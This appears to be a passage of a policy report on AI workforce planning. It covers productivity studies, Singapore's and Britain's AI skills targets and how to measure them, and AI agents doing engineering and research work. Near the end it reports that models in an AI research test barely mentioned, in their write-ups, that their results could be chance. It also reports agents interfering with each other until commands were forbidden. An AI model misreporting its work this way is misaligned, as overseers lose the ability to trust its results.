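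The benefits of AI may also appear at different plants from the costs. McElheran and colleagues estimate that, in companies with several sites, AI use at some plants raised labour productivity by 40% at the plants that did not use it. This estimate is large enough to need the same caution as the 44% loss. But if even a small part of the gain is real, judging an AI project only by the plant that runs it would understate its value.

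The length of the dip is uncertain because McElheran and colleagues don't know the exact year each plant adopted AI, and their performance records end in 2022. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described the results as "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the December 2025 abstract doesn't use that phrase. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. That fairly describes a camera on a production line, but people can start using a chatbot in minutes.

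### Gains from generative AI without much preparation

Several studies of generative AI have found benefits even where employers changed very little. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI assistant built into the email, meeting and writing software they already used. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email. They also worked less outside normal hours.

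Two hours a week is a substantial saving for almost no preparation, so AI can be useful without new systems. But Dillon and colleagues detected no change in how much other work people did or in the kinds of task they took on. The saved time had no measurable effect on what the firms produced. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes the assistant, though the random selection makes the result more trustworthy than a typical supplier's survey.

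Software developers have made larger gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies. Those who used a coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6% to 46%. None of the companies had to reorganise first, but large software teams usually already have automated tests, shared records of every change and code review. They had made most of the complementary investments years earlier for other reasons.

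*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents improved most, while the best ones became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was trained on the company's past support conversations, including those of its best agents, so a company that hadn't kept such records couldn't have built the same tool.

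*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a Danish study, is harder to reconcile with the case for complementary investments. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Many of the employers had provided training or their own chatbots. These measures increased use and made the chatbots more helpful, but users still saved only about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The workers answered in late 2023 and 2024, so later models might save more time, but the result suggests that training and a company chatbot may not be enough to produce large gains.

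*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4%. The study covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It uses adoption by similar American firms to separate the effect of AI from other strengths of the European firms that adopted it. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, and the gains were larger where firms also invested in software, data or training. This last result is closer to the test that Li and Liu's article lacks. But firms choose how much to invest, and those that spend more on training may also have better managers, which could explain some of their larger gains.

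On this evidence, a planner can expect individuals to save some time soon after they get a good assistant. Larger gains are most likely where the work already produces good data and someone checks the results, as in software and customer support. The housing association has neither for its repairs. Connecting the assistant to the repairs system and asking two experienced officers to check its answers would probably achieve more than another round of general training. All five studies used older tools than those now on sale. AI agents that can carry out a whole task could save much more than two hours of email, but they would also need more access to company systems, which makes the security gaps more serious.

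### Two school trials

In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons using Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That is more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and enough to move an average pupil past about one in ten classmates. Stronger pupils benefited most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and weaker pupils.

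*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a less successful trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils could use an AI tutor inside Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence of how much they would have learned by using it more often.

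The teachers may have made the difference, because a teacher who builds a lesson around a tutor ensures that pupils use it. But the two trials also differed in the tutor, the country, the pupils and the resources the schools already had. A tutor can add more where textbooks and trained teachers are scarce, and a typical year's progress may also be smaller there. Tennessee pupils could already practise on Khan Academy, so the AI tutor had to improve on a useful product. Google also had an interest in the success of its own tutor.

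A clean comparison would randomly assign similar schools to receive either an AI tutor alone or the same tutor with lesson plans and teacher training. A third group would use the same lesson plans without AI, to check whether better lessons produced the gain. An employer with several offices could test its own training in the same way.

### Countries with users but weak foundations

A country can have the same imbalance as the housing association. Its people may get free chatbots as soon as anyone else, but its power supply, networks and schools limit how much they can do with them.

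Microsoft regularly estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 in each country used a generative AI product. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the "Global North", broadly the richer countries, with the "Global South".

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
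| Generative AI use, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

People in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use generative AI as people in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access lowers the ratio to 1.3, and dividing by digital skills lowers it to 1.2. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different sources and years, and those for AI use exclude children and older people. It suggests that much of the gap is associated with differences in internet access and basic digital skills. It doesn't prove that either causes the gap, since countries with better networks are also better off in other ways.

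The gap in AI use between the Global North and South is still growing. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the North used AI, compared with 16.2% in the South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese article on the next edition of Microsoft's report. Use was growing in the South too, but more slowly.

Microsoft bases the estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for its market share and for internet access. The estimates are probably less reliable where most people go online by phone and few use Microsoft software. Someone who asked one question in three months also counts the same as someone who uses AI all day. The United States leads the world in AI research but came 21st in both quarters, which is another reason not to treat the ranking as a measure of overall strength.

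AI users need local access to electricity and the internet. The World Bank's October 2026 article *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa remain offline. Even where there is electricity, it may fail every afternoon. A clinic can prepare for outages by using AI that works on a phone without a connection. The World Bank recommends such small, specialised tools for many poorer countries, though they can't do everything a large model can.

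Computing power is easier to obtain from abroad, and most countries already use foreign data centres, as the London hospital uses American models. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI. The United States and China together host 86% of the world's capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. A domestic data centre matters more when the law requires records to stay in the country, when connections abroad are slow or expensive, or when a government fears that a foreign supplier could cut it off. Otherwise the money may do more good spent on reliable electricity.

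The World Bank also finds that about 23% of formal firms in India use AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses. The American figure is more than double the Census Bureau's, so the surveys must measure AI use differently, and comparing simple with advanced uses is more informative than comparing the totals. Indian firms can start with the same chatbots as American ones, but slow broadband, power cuts and weak adult literacy make it harder for them to adopt advanced uses.

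### Languages with little data

Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, so they work worst in languages with little online text. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), from a Microsoft research group, tested whether this slows adoption across 147 economies, adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. Countries where such languages dominate had about 20% fewer AI users than these other factors predicted. For example, a country expected to have 15% of its people using AI would have about 12%.

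Microsoft's researchers attribute this difference to language. That is plausible but hard to prove by comparing countries, because countries with these languages may also have weaker schools or fewer useful local websites. The data also measure how much people use AI, not how well it serves them, so a farmer who gets poor advice in Yoruba would still count as a user.

Recent growth in AI use in Japan and South Korea supports the idea that language affects adoption. On one standard test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o scored nine points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages differed by no more than two points. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, AI use rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan and from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea. New government policies and better products may explain part of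 the increase.

Neither country had to close the gap alone, because American companies improved their models for everyone, which is another case of borrowing research successfully. But Japanese and Korean have a lot of text online and many paying customers. A country whose main language has neither is in the same position as the Māori broadcaster, and may need to collect recordings and documents itself and pay speakers to test the models.

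### Unfilled jobs in American data centres

Rich countries can also run short of the people who maintain the infrastructure. Half of the technician jobs that American data-centre firms advertise stay open for more than a month (Hale, *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, December 2026). AI services depend on technicians to replace failed parts and keep the power and cooling running, but most AI workforce plans don't mention them.

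A month is not very long to fill a skilled job, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a crisis. It would be more useful alongside hiring times for similar jobs in other industries, or the rise in technicians' pay. Other reports describe the same problem. In September, the staffing company Kelly Services found an acute shortage of skilled data-centre workers (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). Kelly is paid to find workers for these employers, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.

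A lack of skilled labour could also slow the construction of new data centres, despite billions of dollars in funding, according to *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026). A Google data-centre manager spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of open jobs in skilled trades (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*). That number covers the whole country, including many electricians and plumbers who would work on houses, hospitals and factories.

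Unfilled technician jobs might affect an office in Ohio indirectly, through higher prices or limits on use if new capacity arrives late. A workforce plan for a country that builds its own data centres should therefore count technicians and electricians under infrastructure. A country that rents its computing abroad needs far fewer of them.

Kelly suggests recruiting from telecommunications and electricity grid companies, which could fill jobs quickly because the skills are similar. But data centres also need network connections and grid power, so hiring engineers from a utility leaves it with fewer people to connect new data centres. Training new technicians takes longer but doesn't create a shortage at the companies data centres depend on.

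## Setting and checking workforce targets: Singapore's plan

Once a government knows which layer of its AI workforce is short of people, it has to decide how many to add and by when, and then find out whether they made a difference. Singapore is useful to study because it has planned by layer since 2023 and has revised its targets once. Its ministers also answer written questions from members of parliament (MPs), so outsiders can check some of the results.

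### Creators, practitioners and users

In December 2023 the Government of Singapore set out what it wanted from each of three groups. Creators are top researchers and inventors who produce new AI and find new uses for it. Practitioners are technology workers who can build AI systems and deploy them in organisations. Users are firms and workers that use AI products in their work.

Singapore's groups roughly match the research, deployment and user layers, but the deployment layer includes some people outside Singapore's practitioner group. A lawyer who approves AI systems or a doctor who tests them belongs to the deployment layer, but Singapore's plan would probably count them as users because they aren't technology workers.

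The government's main numerical target was to triple the number of practitioners to 15,000 in five years. It planned to do this through a bigger apprenticeship programme, more company placements, courses for students, retraining and immigration. It set no target number for creators, which makes sense because a few outstanding researchers can be worth more than many average ones. Instead, it planned a recruitment team and flexible arrangements, such as posts that combine work in Singapore and abroad. By May 2026 one scheme had nine foreign researchers working with local academics.

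A rough check suggests that 15,000 practitioners is not too low. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, put Singapore's workforce at about 3.5 million in an interview that Roy Choudhury reported in *More early adopters of AI needed in Singapore*, so practitioners would make up about 0.4% of it. CSET estimates that AI developers make up 0.3% of employment in the United States, though it defines them differently.

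### How many recruits the target needs

Tripling from 5,000 to 15,000 in five years means adding 10,000 people, or 2,000 a year if nobody leaves. But some practitioners will retire, emigrate or move into other work. The number at the end of each year is:

practitioners at the end = practitioners at the start × (1 − loss rate) + new entrants

Singapore doesn't publish a loss rate. If we assume, for illustration, that a tenth of practitioners leave each year, the country would need about 2,940 entrants a year.

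| Year | At the start | Leave (10%, assumed) | Join | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,942 | 7,442 |
| 2 | 7,442 | 744 | 2,942 | 9,640 |
| 3 | 9,640 | 964 | 2,942 | 11,618 |
| 4 | 11,618 | 1,162 | 2,942 | 13,398 |
| 5 | 13,398 | 1,340 | 2,942 | 15,000 |

Nearly a third of the recruits would replace people who had left. A planner who recruited 2,000 a year without allowing for departures would end up with about 11,100 practitioners. After reaching 15,000, Singapore would still need 1,500 recruits a year to stay at that level.

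The number of entrants needed depends heavily on the loss rate. Singapore would need about 2,460 a year at a 5% loss rate and about 3,970 at 20%. Halving the rate from 10% to 5% would reduce the number needed by about 480 a year, and may cost less than training that many more people. Someone who moves from one Singaporean bank to another is a loss to the first bank but not to the country, so an employer should expect a higher loss rate than the government does.

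### Where the recruits could come from

The AI Apprenticeship Programme is the closest match to the target. Apprentices work on projects commissioned by companies, and full-time AI engineers supervise them, so they practise deployment as well as study it. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information reported in *MDDI's Response to PQ on Impact Assessment of Investments into AI Manpower* (2026) that more than 85% of graduates took AI engineering jobs across the economy. The rest joined AI Singapore, the national programme that trains them.

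Those are excellent results, but the programme had produced only a little over 400 practitioners since 2018, or about 50 a year. Meeting the target requires at least 2,000 a year.

Broader schemes reach more people. The TechSkills Accelerator had placed more than 24,300 people in technology jobs since 2016, or about 2,400 a year, according to *National AI Impact Programme* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Longer courses for people changing careers also lead to new jobs. In *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Education reported that 8,000 people completed such courses in information technology between June 2022 and March 2025. Of these, 44% found a new job within six months, or about 1,200 people a year.

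Most of these jobs were probably not in AI. Even if no trainee is counted twice, the three schemes would have to send more than half their successful trainees into AI work to supply 2,000 practitioners a year, and about four in five to supply 2,940. Universities and immigration will probably have to provide many of the recruits.

In August 2026 the government announced a newer scheme with almost 2,000 job and training places in AI, data, cybersecurity and software, in which employers hire people first and train them afterwards (Human Resources Online's *IMDA to open up 2,000 job and training opportunities* (2026)). The design is promising because employers have good reason to make training useful for people they have already hired. But AI shares these places with the other fields, so the scheme can't meet even one year's need for AI practitioners.

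### The 2026 revision

In its May 2026 update, the Singapore government kept the practitioner target and brought together several new targets that ministries had announced earlier that year.

| Target | Period | Layer it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 AI practitioners | Five years from 2023 | Deployment |
| 40,000 technology professionals retrained | Three years | Deployment |
| 100,000 "AI bilingual" workers | Three years | User |
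| 10,000 enterprises supported in using AI | Three years | User |
| Over S$1 billion for public AI research and talent | 2025 to 2030 | Research |

AI bilingual workers are experts who can use AI to redesign their own work. The programme for them starts with accountants and lawyers and will then extend to fields such as marketing and human resources. The government hopes these workers will show their colleagues what to do.

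It called "the growing value of non-AI specialists" the biggest shift since 2023. It reasoned that AI has become more capable, cheaper to deploy and easier to use, so an accountant can now do much more with it unaided. Knowledge of the work itself then becomes scarce, such as which client always sends the wrong invoices and which figures an auditor will question. Most firms are still experimenting, and the government fears that a small group of businesses and workers will pull far ahead of the rest.

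The argument fits the hospital example, where it took clinicians to notice that an AI system had added up drug doses wrongly. But training more experts can create more work for engineers. An accountant who designs a better way to check invoices may still need someone to connect the AI system to the firm's ledger and decide who can see the results. If 100,000 people have ideas like this, a shortage of practitioners will matter more.

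### What makes an accountant "bilingual"

The accountants' course best shows what the 100,000 target may mean in practice. The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA) offers 29.5 hours of self-paced online lessons, with a digital badge at the end. By August 2026 more than 15,000 people had enrolled, according to The Accountant, a trade publication. ISCA wants to train 60,000 people, about half the profession, in three years.

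If everyone who finished this course counted as AI bilingual, one profession could supply 60% of the national target. Four days of lessons could teach an experienced auditor where AI tools tend to go wrong, but they are unlikely to be enough to teach most auditors to redesign an audit, which is much closer to what the government says it wants.

The government had not settled the standard when it launched the programme. In March 2026 Josephine Teo compared AI skill to a language, which takes a minimum number of words to speak fluently, and said the government still had to work out the "minimum vocabulary" for an accountant or a lawyer (The Straits Times' *Singapore to monitor employment, wage growth as it rolls out AI programme*). Basing the standard on a task instead would help. An accountant could count as bilingual after changing one real procedure, measuring the result and getting a colleague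 to check it.

ISCA also connects firms with consultants who help them adopt AI, and public grants pay up to half the cost for smaller firms. To qualify, a firm needs at least S$1 million in paid-up capital and must already "have systems and data in place". These requirements keep consultants from wasting time on firms that aren't ready, but they also exclude firms whose main problem is disordered records, and those firms may need the help most.

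The target for technology professionals has a similar definition problem because it includes final-year students (Singapore Economic Development Board, 2026), and so mixes retraining for current staff with preparation for a first job. People Matters reports that the course begins with 18 hours of online modules, after which participants get S$600 in credits for AI coding tools. A student who takes the course and becomes an AI engineer could count toward both the 40,000 and the 15,000, so adding the two targets together could count some people twice.

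### Leslie Teo's criticism

Leslie Teo, a senior director at AI Singapore who helped to design Singapore's approach, is also its best-known critic. In a March 2026 interview, published in The Star's *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says*, he warned that the country risked concentrating on certified AI users when it also needed people who can build AI.

He also thinks public training moves too slowly. Providers have to design a course, get it approved and introduce it through formal systems, so the content can be years out of date by the time officials approve it. Because AI is cheaper than junior staff, he expects firms to give new recruits less on-the-job training than they used to. He wants the government to treat early-career training as a public good. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has since given a related warning that firms should not "automate away the learning"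 in routine work (CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026)).

Leslie Teo's last argument is that a country that only uses other people's AI has little say in how the technology develops. His employer, AI Singapore, has built language models for Southeast Asia, called SEA-LION, which organisations in the region have put to use more than 60 times. AI Singapore also trains builders, so it would gain if money shifted towards training them and developing models.

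The government argues that most people will never need to build AI. "Keeping people relevant does not mean turning everyone into an AI engineer," Josephine Teo said in August 2026. She argued that people's expertise and judgement would remain essential, and would be more valuable if they could use AI well. Even if the plan for 15,000 practitioners succeeded completely, it would leave almost all of the country's 3.5 million workers untrained.

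The government and Leslie Teo disagree less than it first appears, because the government's plan includes builders and Teo doesn't object to training users. But courses for users are much easier to expand. Singapore's Ministry of Education reported in *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026) that more than 105,000 people took a publicly supported AI course in 2025. The apprenticeship has trained about 400 builders in eight years. A government under pressure to show progress could therefore drift toward the outcome Teo fears without choosing to.

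His complaint about outdated courses is strongest for lessons on particular products. A guide to one company's chatbot may be useless within a year, but an accountant will still need to know how to trace a figure back to its source. The government also plans to give people who take selected AI courses six months of free access to premium tools, so they can practise on current products even if the course material describes older ones. ISCA says it will keep updating its lessons. Neither measure helps builders much, because they need experienced engineers to supervise them.

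### Ten million British workers

The United Kingdom's AI Skills Boost programme puts far more weight on mass training. It aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million people in small and medium-sized firms. The courses teach people to use simple AI tools for tasks such as drafting text and administration, and some take less than 20 minutes, according to the UK government's *Free AI training for all*. Anyone who completes a selected course gets a virtual badge. Singapore's course for accountants is nearly 90 times as long as a 20-minute course.

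There is a reasonable case for starting with the basics. Only 21% of British workers feel confident using AI at work. Phil Smith, chair of the public body Skills England, argues in *AI Skills Boost* (2026) that too many people lack the digital and AI skills they need for work. Skills England has checked the selected courses against a common standard, which should exclude at least some poor ones. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Barclays provide the training at no cost to the government, so it could be worthwhile even if each person learns only a little.

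However, the programme's results are almost impossible to judge. By January 2026 its partners had reported 1,001,147 completed courses, according to the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026). Someone who finished five courses is counted five times. The courses range from short introductions to advanced training in machine learning, and include courses that the partner companies gave their own employees. The government won't break down the total by company or course because it considers the data commercially sensitive.

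Singapore publishes the numbers of both learners and course places. In 2025 its 105,000 AI learners took 137,000 places. At the same ratio, Britain's million courses would represent about 770,000 people, but the true number could be much lower. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in June 2026 that the programme's website had 65,965 registered learners. Many courses run on the companies' own websites, so this figure is consistent with the million but doesn't show how many people were trained.

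The government's estimate of the benefits is also mostly an assumption. It assumes that training raises each worker's output by 1%, then multiplies this by 10 million workers and average output of about £77,000 to get more than £7.5 billion a year. Someone who took only a 20-minute course would therefore produce about £770 more every year. The government calls the figure highly uncertain and says it will monitor the returns. According to a ministerial answer from April 2026, it evaluates the AI courses it pays for, but the companies pay for these ones.

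Britain has reason to be careful, because its last programme of this kind went wrong. *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* (Patel, 2026), an article in the education newspaper FE Week, describes the paper's earlier investigation of the "skills toolkit", a website of free courses that opened during the pandemic. Officials had counted web hits as registrations, and had recorded some people as completing a course after they looked at a page for three minutes. Patel also found that about 60% of the courses listed on the new AI Skills Hub charge a fee, although the basic ones from the largest companies are mostly free.

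The same announcement also offered builders some help, with £27 million to fill or create up to 1,000 local technology jobs and fund new courses, and scholarships for up to 100 master's students. Other British schemes, such as apprenticeships and conversion courses, train more builders. The deployment layer has no headline number comparable to the 10 million target, but that doesn't show Britain has neglected it. The bigger danger is that the target gives false reassurance, because a minister who can report 10 million trained workers may find it hard to argue for money to fix the records and systems those workers use.

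### Better measures

Certificates, licences and logins are popular measures because they are easy to count automatically. They are useful for managing a programme, since a course with no students isn't working. But all of them can rise without anyone changing how they do their job. They also become less reliable once they are targets, because a training agency that must deliver 100,000 certificates can meet that target more easily with short, simple courses than with long ones that people might fail.

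Each easy measure has a more demanding version:

| Easy to report | A better test |
|---|---|
| People with a certificate | People who can show a task they now do differently, with a measured result |
| Practitioners trained | Practitioners in AI jobs at the end of the year, with the numbers who joined and left |
| Pilots funded | Systems still in routine use a year after launch |
| Firms supported | Supported firms where a whole process is faster, cheaper or more accurate |
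| Licences and logins | The share of planted errors that users catch |
| Vacancies advertised | The time it takes to fill a post at the usual pay |

Singapore has some of the information for the third row. The government's AI incubator has supported more than 60 trial projects, and the May update describes three with clear benefits. One halved the time planners take to draft conditions for land sales. Another cut the time needed to report on a computer system's security weaknesses from two weeks to a day. The third more than doubled the company regulator's capacity to check financial statements. These are real changes to work, but a government will pick its best examples. The incubator would be a remarkable success if 40 of the 60 projects were still in use a year later, and it might have been worth the money even if only these three were, though officials would then need to find out what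 stopped the rest.

A count of live systems should include only those that enough people used in the past week, with "enough" set before the launch.

To find out whether training changed people's work, a planner needs to compare them with people who haven't had it yet. Suppose 200 accounting firms apply for a course that has room for 100. The organiser could draw lots, train half the firms in January and the rest in July, and in June compare how long the two groups take to complete a client's monthly accounts and how many corrections they make. This costs little more than training everyone in the order they applied. The comparison would also show whether the course is enough by itself. Trevor Yu, of Nanyang Technological University, argues in *Workers shouldn't have to figure out AI on their own* (2026) that real change requires employers to redesign work job by job. Singapore has a grant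 for such redesign, so the organiser could offer it to half the trained firms and see what it adds.

The time it takes to fill posts is the best check on a target for practitioners, because it reflects what employers need. If the number of practitioners doubles but a hospital still waits eight months for an engineer, either demand has grown faster than supply or the training produces the wrong skills. A shorter wait may only mean that employers have stopped looking, so the planner should also check that the number of posts and the pay on offer haven't fallen.

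Errors are harder to measure, since a rise in the number caught could mean that people check more carefully or that the AI makes more mistakes. A manager can tell which by planting known mistakes. If the manager adds 50 wrong figures to practice reports and the staff find 35, they catch 70%. Repeating the test every six months would show whether they grow careless as they get used to the tool. The company regulator's staff also needed new measures. Generative AI can give different answers to the same question, so they judged their system on its consistency and compliance with regulations as well as its accuracy.

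### What Singapore has not published

The May update reports "good momentum" toward 15,000 practitioners but gives no current number. Two and a half years into a five-year target, an even pace would have brought the total to about 10,000. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the country is ahead or behind without a current count and a definition of "practitioner" precise enough for others to repeat the count. The government also needs to publish how many people join and leave the AI workforce each year, because a shortfall caused by emigration calls for a different response from one caused by too few graduates.

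One MP asked what share of each year's apprentices AI Singapore had hired itself, since hiring its own graduates would make the placement rate overstate demand from other employers. In *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on AI Singapore's AI Apprenticeship Programme*, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information referred the MP to its earlier answer, which gives only the total since 2018. AI Singapore hired no more than 15% of apprentices over that period, which suggests that its own hiring did not raise the placement rate much, but the share could have changed in recent years.

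Information on pay is also missing, because the Ministry of Education doesn't track the wages of people who take the career-change courses. Its reason is that many things affect wages. For shorter courses, it generally doesn't track whether people find new jobs either, because the aim is to help them in the jobs they have. It relies on a survey that asks learners whether the training made them better at their work. People who have just given up their evenings for a course may overstate how much it helped.

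Comparing learners' wages with those of similar people who missed out on a place would deal with much of the difficulty of using wages as a measure. Other parts of the government already rely on pay. In *Oral Answer to PQ on Good Jobs*, Singapore's Ministry of Manpower called wages the most objective indicator of job quality, and Josephine Teo has said the government will watch employment and wages to judge the AI programme. The learners' own pay would be a far better test of the courses than national wages, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the training of 100,000 accountants and lawyers.

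Spending is also hard to track. The Ministry of Manpower was asked how much support employers had received for AI. Its *Written Answer to PQ on AI Capability Building Support* (2026) explained that some schemes were too new for meaningful figures. In older ones, AI is often part of a larger project, and the government doesn't record its cost separately. Both explanations are fair, but the first will stop applying as projects finish. The May update also doesn't divide the S$1 billion between research and talent, so the balance between the layers is unclear even in the budget.

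During the February 2026 budget debate, MPs asked for annual figures on new jobs, jobs lost to AI, the time taken to move a worker into a new role, and the share of smaller firms that have moved beyond pilots (Lee, 2026, *MPs urge clear targets to measure impact of S'pore's AI push*). Jasmin Lau, a junior minister, said the government would shift its funding from adoption toward the harder work of changing how organisations operate. She promised accountability but didn't want paperwork to drive away small firms already short of time and money.

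That is a good reason not to make every firm fill in a long report. A year after support ends, the government could instead visit a random sample of 300 of the 10,000 firms. This would estimate the share with a working system to within about six percentage points, and the other 9,700 firms would have no extra forms.

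## How AI that does engineering work changes the mix

Singapore's target of 15,000 practitioners by 2028 assumes that people will do the engineering. In 2026, AI agents took over much of that work at some software companies, so a workforce plan now has to account for them. How much they change the plan depends on which parts of deployment they can do.

### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its developers wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rules out many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun.

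Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others saw only the changes and looked for reasons they were wrong. About two minutes into the full run, the copies began interfering with each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and corrected the process instead of the code.

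The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it, and says Bun would never have spared them. The agents did work that otherwise wouldn't have been done, which is one reason a planner can't simply subtract three engineers from the headcount.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, similarly rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, who led the work, said it took about $120,000 in AI charges and three weeks of his time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub advertised this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026)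 notes that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. They made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026).

### Why a hospital is harder than a rewrite

Both teams could tell quickly whether the new code worked. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) considered this crucial to the project. With such tests, an agent can keep changing the code, reading the errors and trying again all night without asking anyone.

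Even these tests missed 19 faults, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step ran in the developers' version but was missing from the users' version.

Engineer's Codex points out that in a rewrite the old program serves as a specification. New software is harder because people often discover what they want only by trying it, and no test can show an agent whether a feature should exist.

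A hospital has few automatic checks of this kind. A doctor has to compare a discharge letter with the patient's notes to find out whether it is right, and some mistakes show up only when the patient comes back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in validation but missed two thirds of cases in use. A ministry has the same difficulty. Software can check that a benefit payment follows the formula, but not that claimants understand the letter or that a court would accept the ministry's reading of the law. An agent also should not be able to grant itself access to confidential records.

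Some of the hospital's work, such as writing and testing the connection to a records system, does suit agents. Suppose coding takes 40% of a deployment engineer's time and agents make it ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so each system takes 64% of the time it did and an engineer can deploy about 56% more of them. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 67%.

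The table shows how this changes the best split of staff in the invented 60-person organisation, in the strict case where no layer can cover for another. As before, a researcher makes 1.5 prototypes a year, an engineer deploys half a system, and users can absorb 25 systems plus one more for each person who trains them.

| What agents speed up | Researchers | Engineers | User trainers | New systems a year |
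|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Coding, by ten times | 19 | 37 | 4 | 28.5 |
| Coding, by ten times, and prototypes, by two | 11 | 41 | 8 | 32 |
| All deployment, by ten times, and prototypes, by two | 19 | 11 | 30 | 55 |

Faster coding reduces the need for engineers, but faster research raises it again because there is more to deploy. The number of engineers falls sharply only in the last row, where agents also do the testing, security and approvals. Half the staff then train users. That result assumes people learn new tools no faster than before, though an AI tutor might help them learn faster.

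### Freelance projects and new research methods

Agents can also do some work that has no automatic check. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, such as design work, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met it on 2.5%.

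That is a very fast rise, and a planner who assumes agents can do only work that a test can grade will soon be wrong. But freelance projects come with a brief and the necessary files, while much of a deployment engineer's job is getting a hospital to agree on the brief and release the files.

Research has a similar divide between carrying out a known method and finding a new one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI. The models had to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this method, and each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

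GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after allowing for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so a better score could have come from chance, and their write-ups mentioned this briefly or not at all. A laboratory would therefore still need people to check each result. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but fell short of the human method.

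This test covered one method, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But the AI company Prime Intellect also found that none of its agents' research runs produced a fundamentally new method. For now, agents are likely to reduce the number of people needed to run experiments before they reduce the number needed to choose them and judge the results.

### If organisations set the pace

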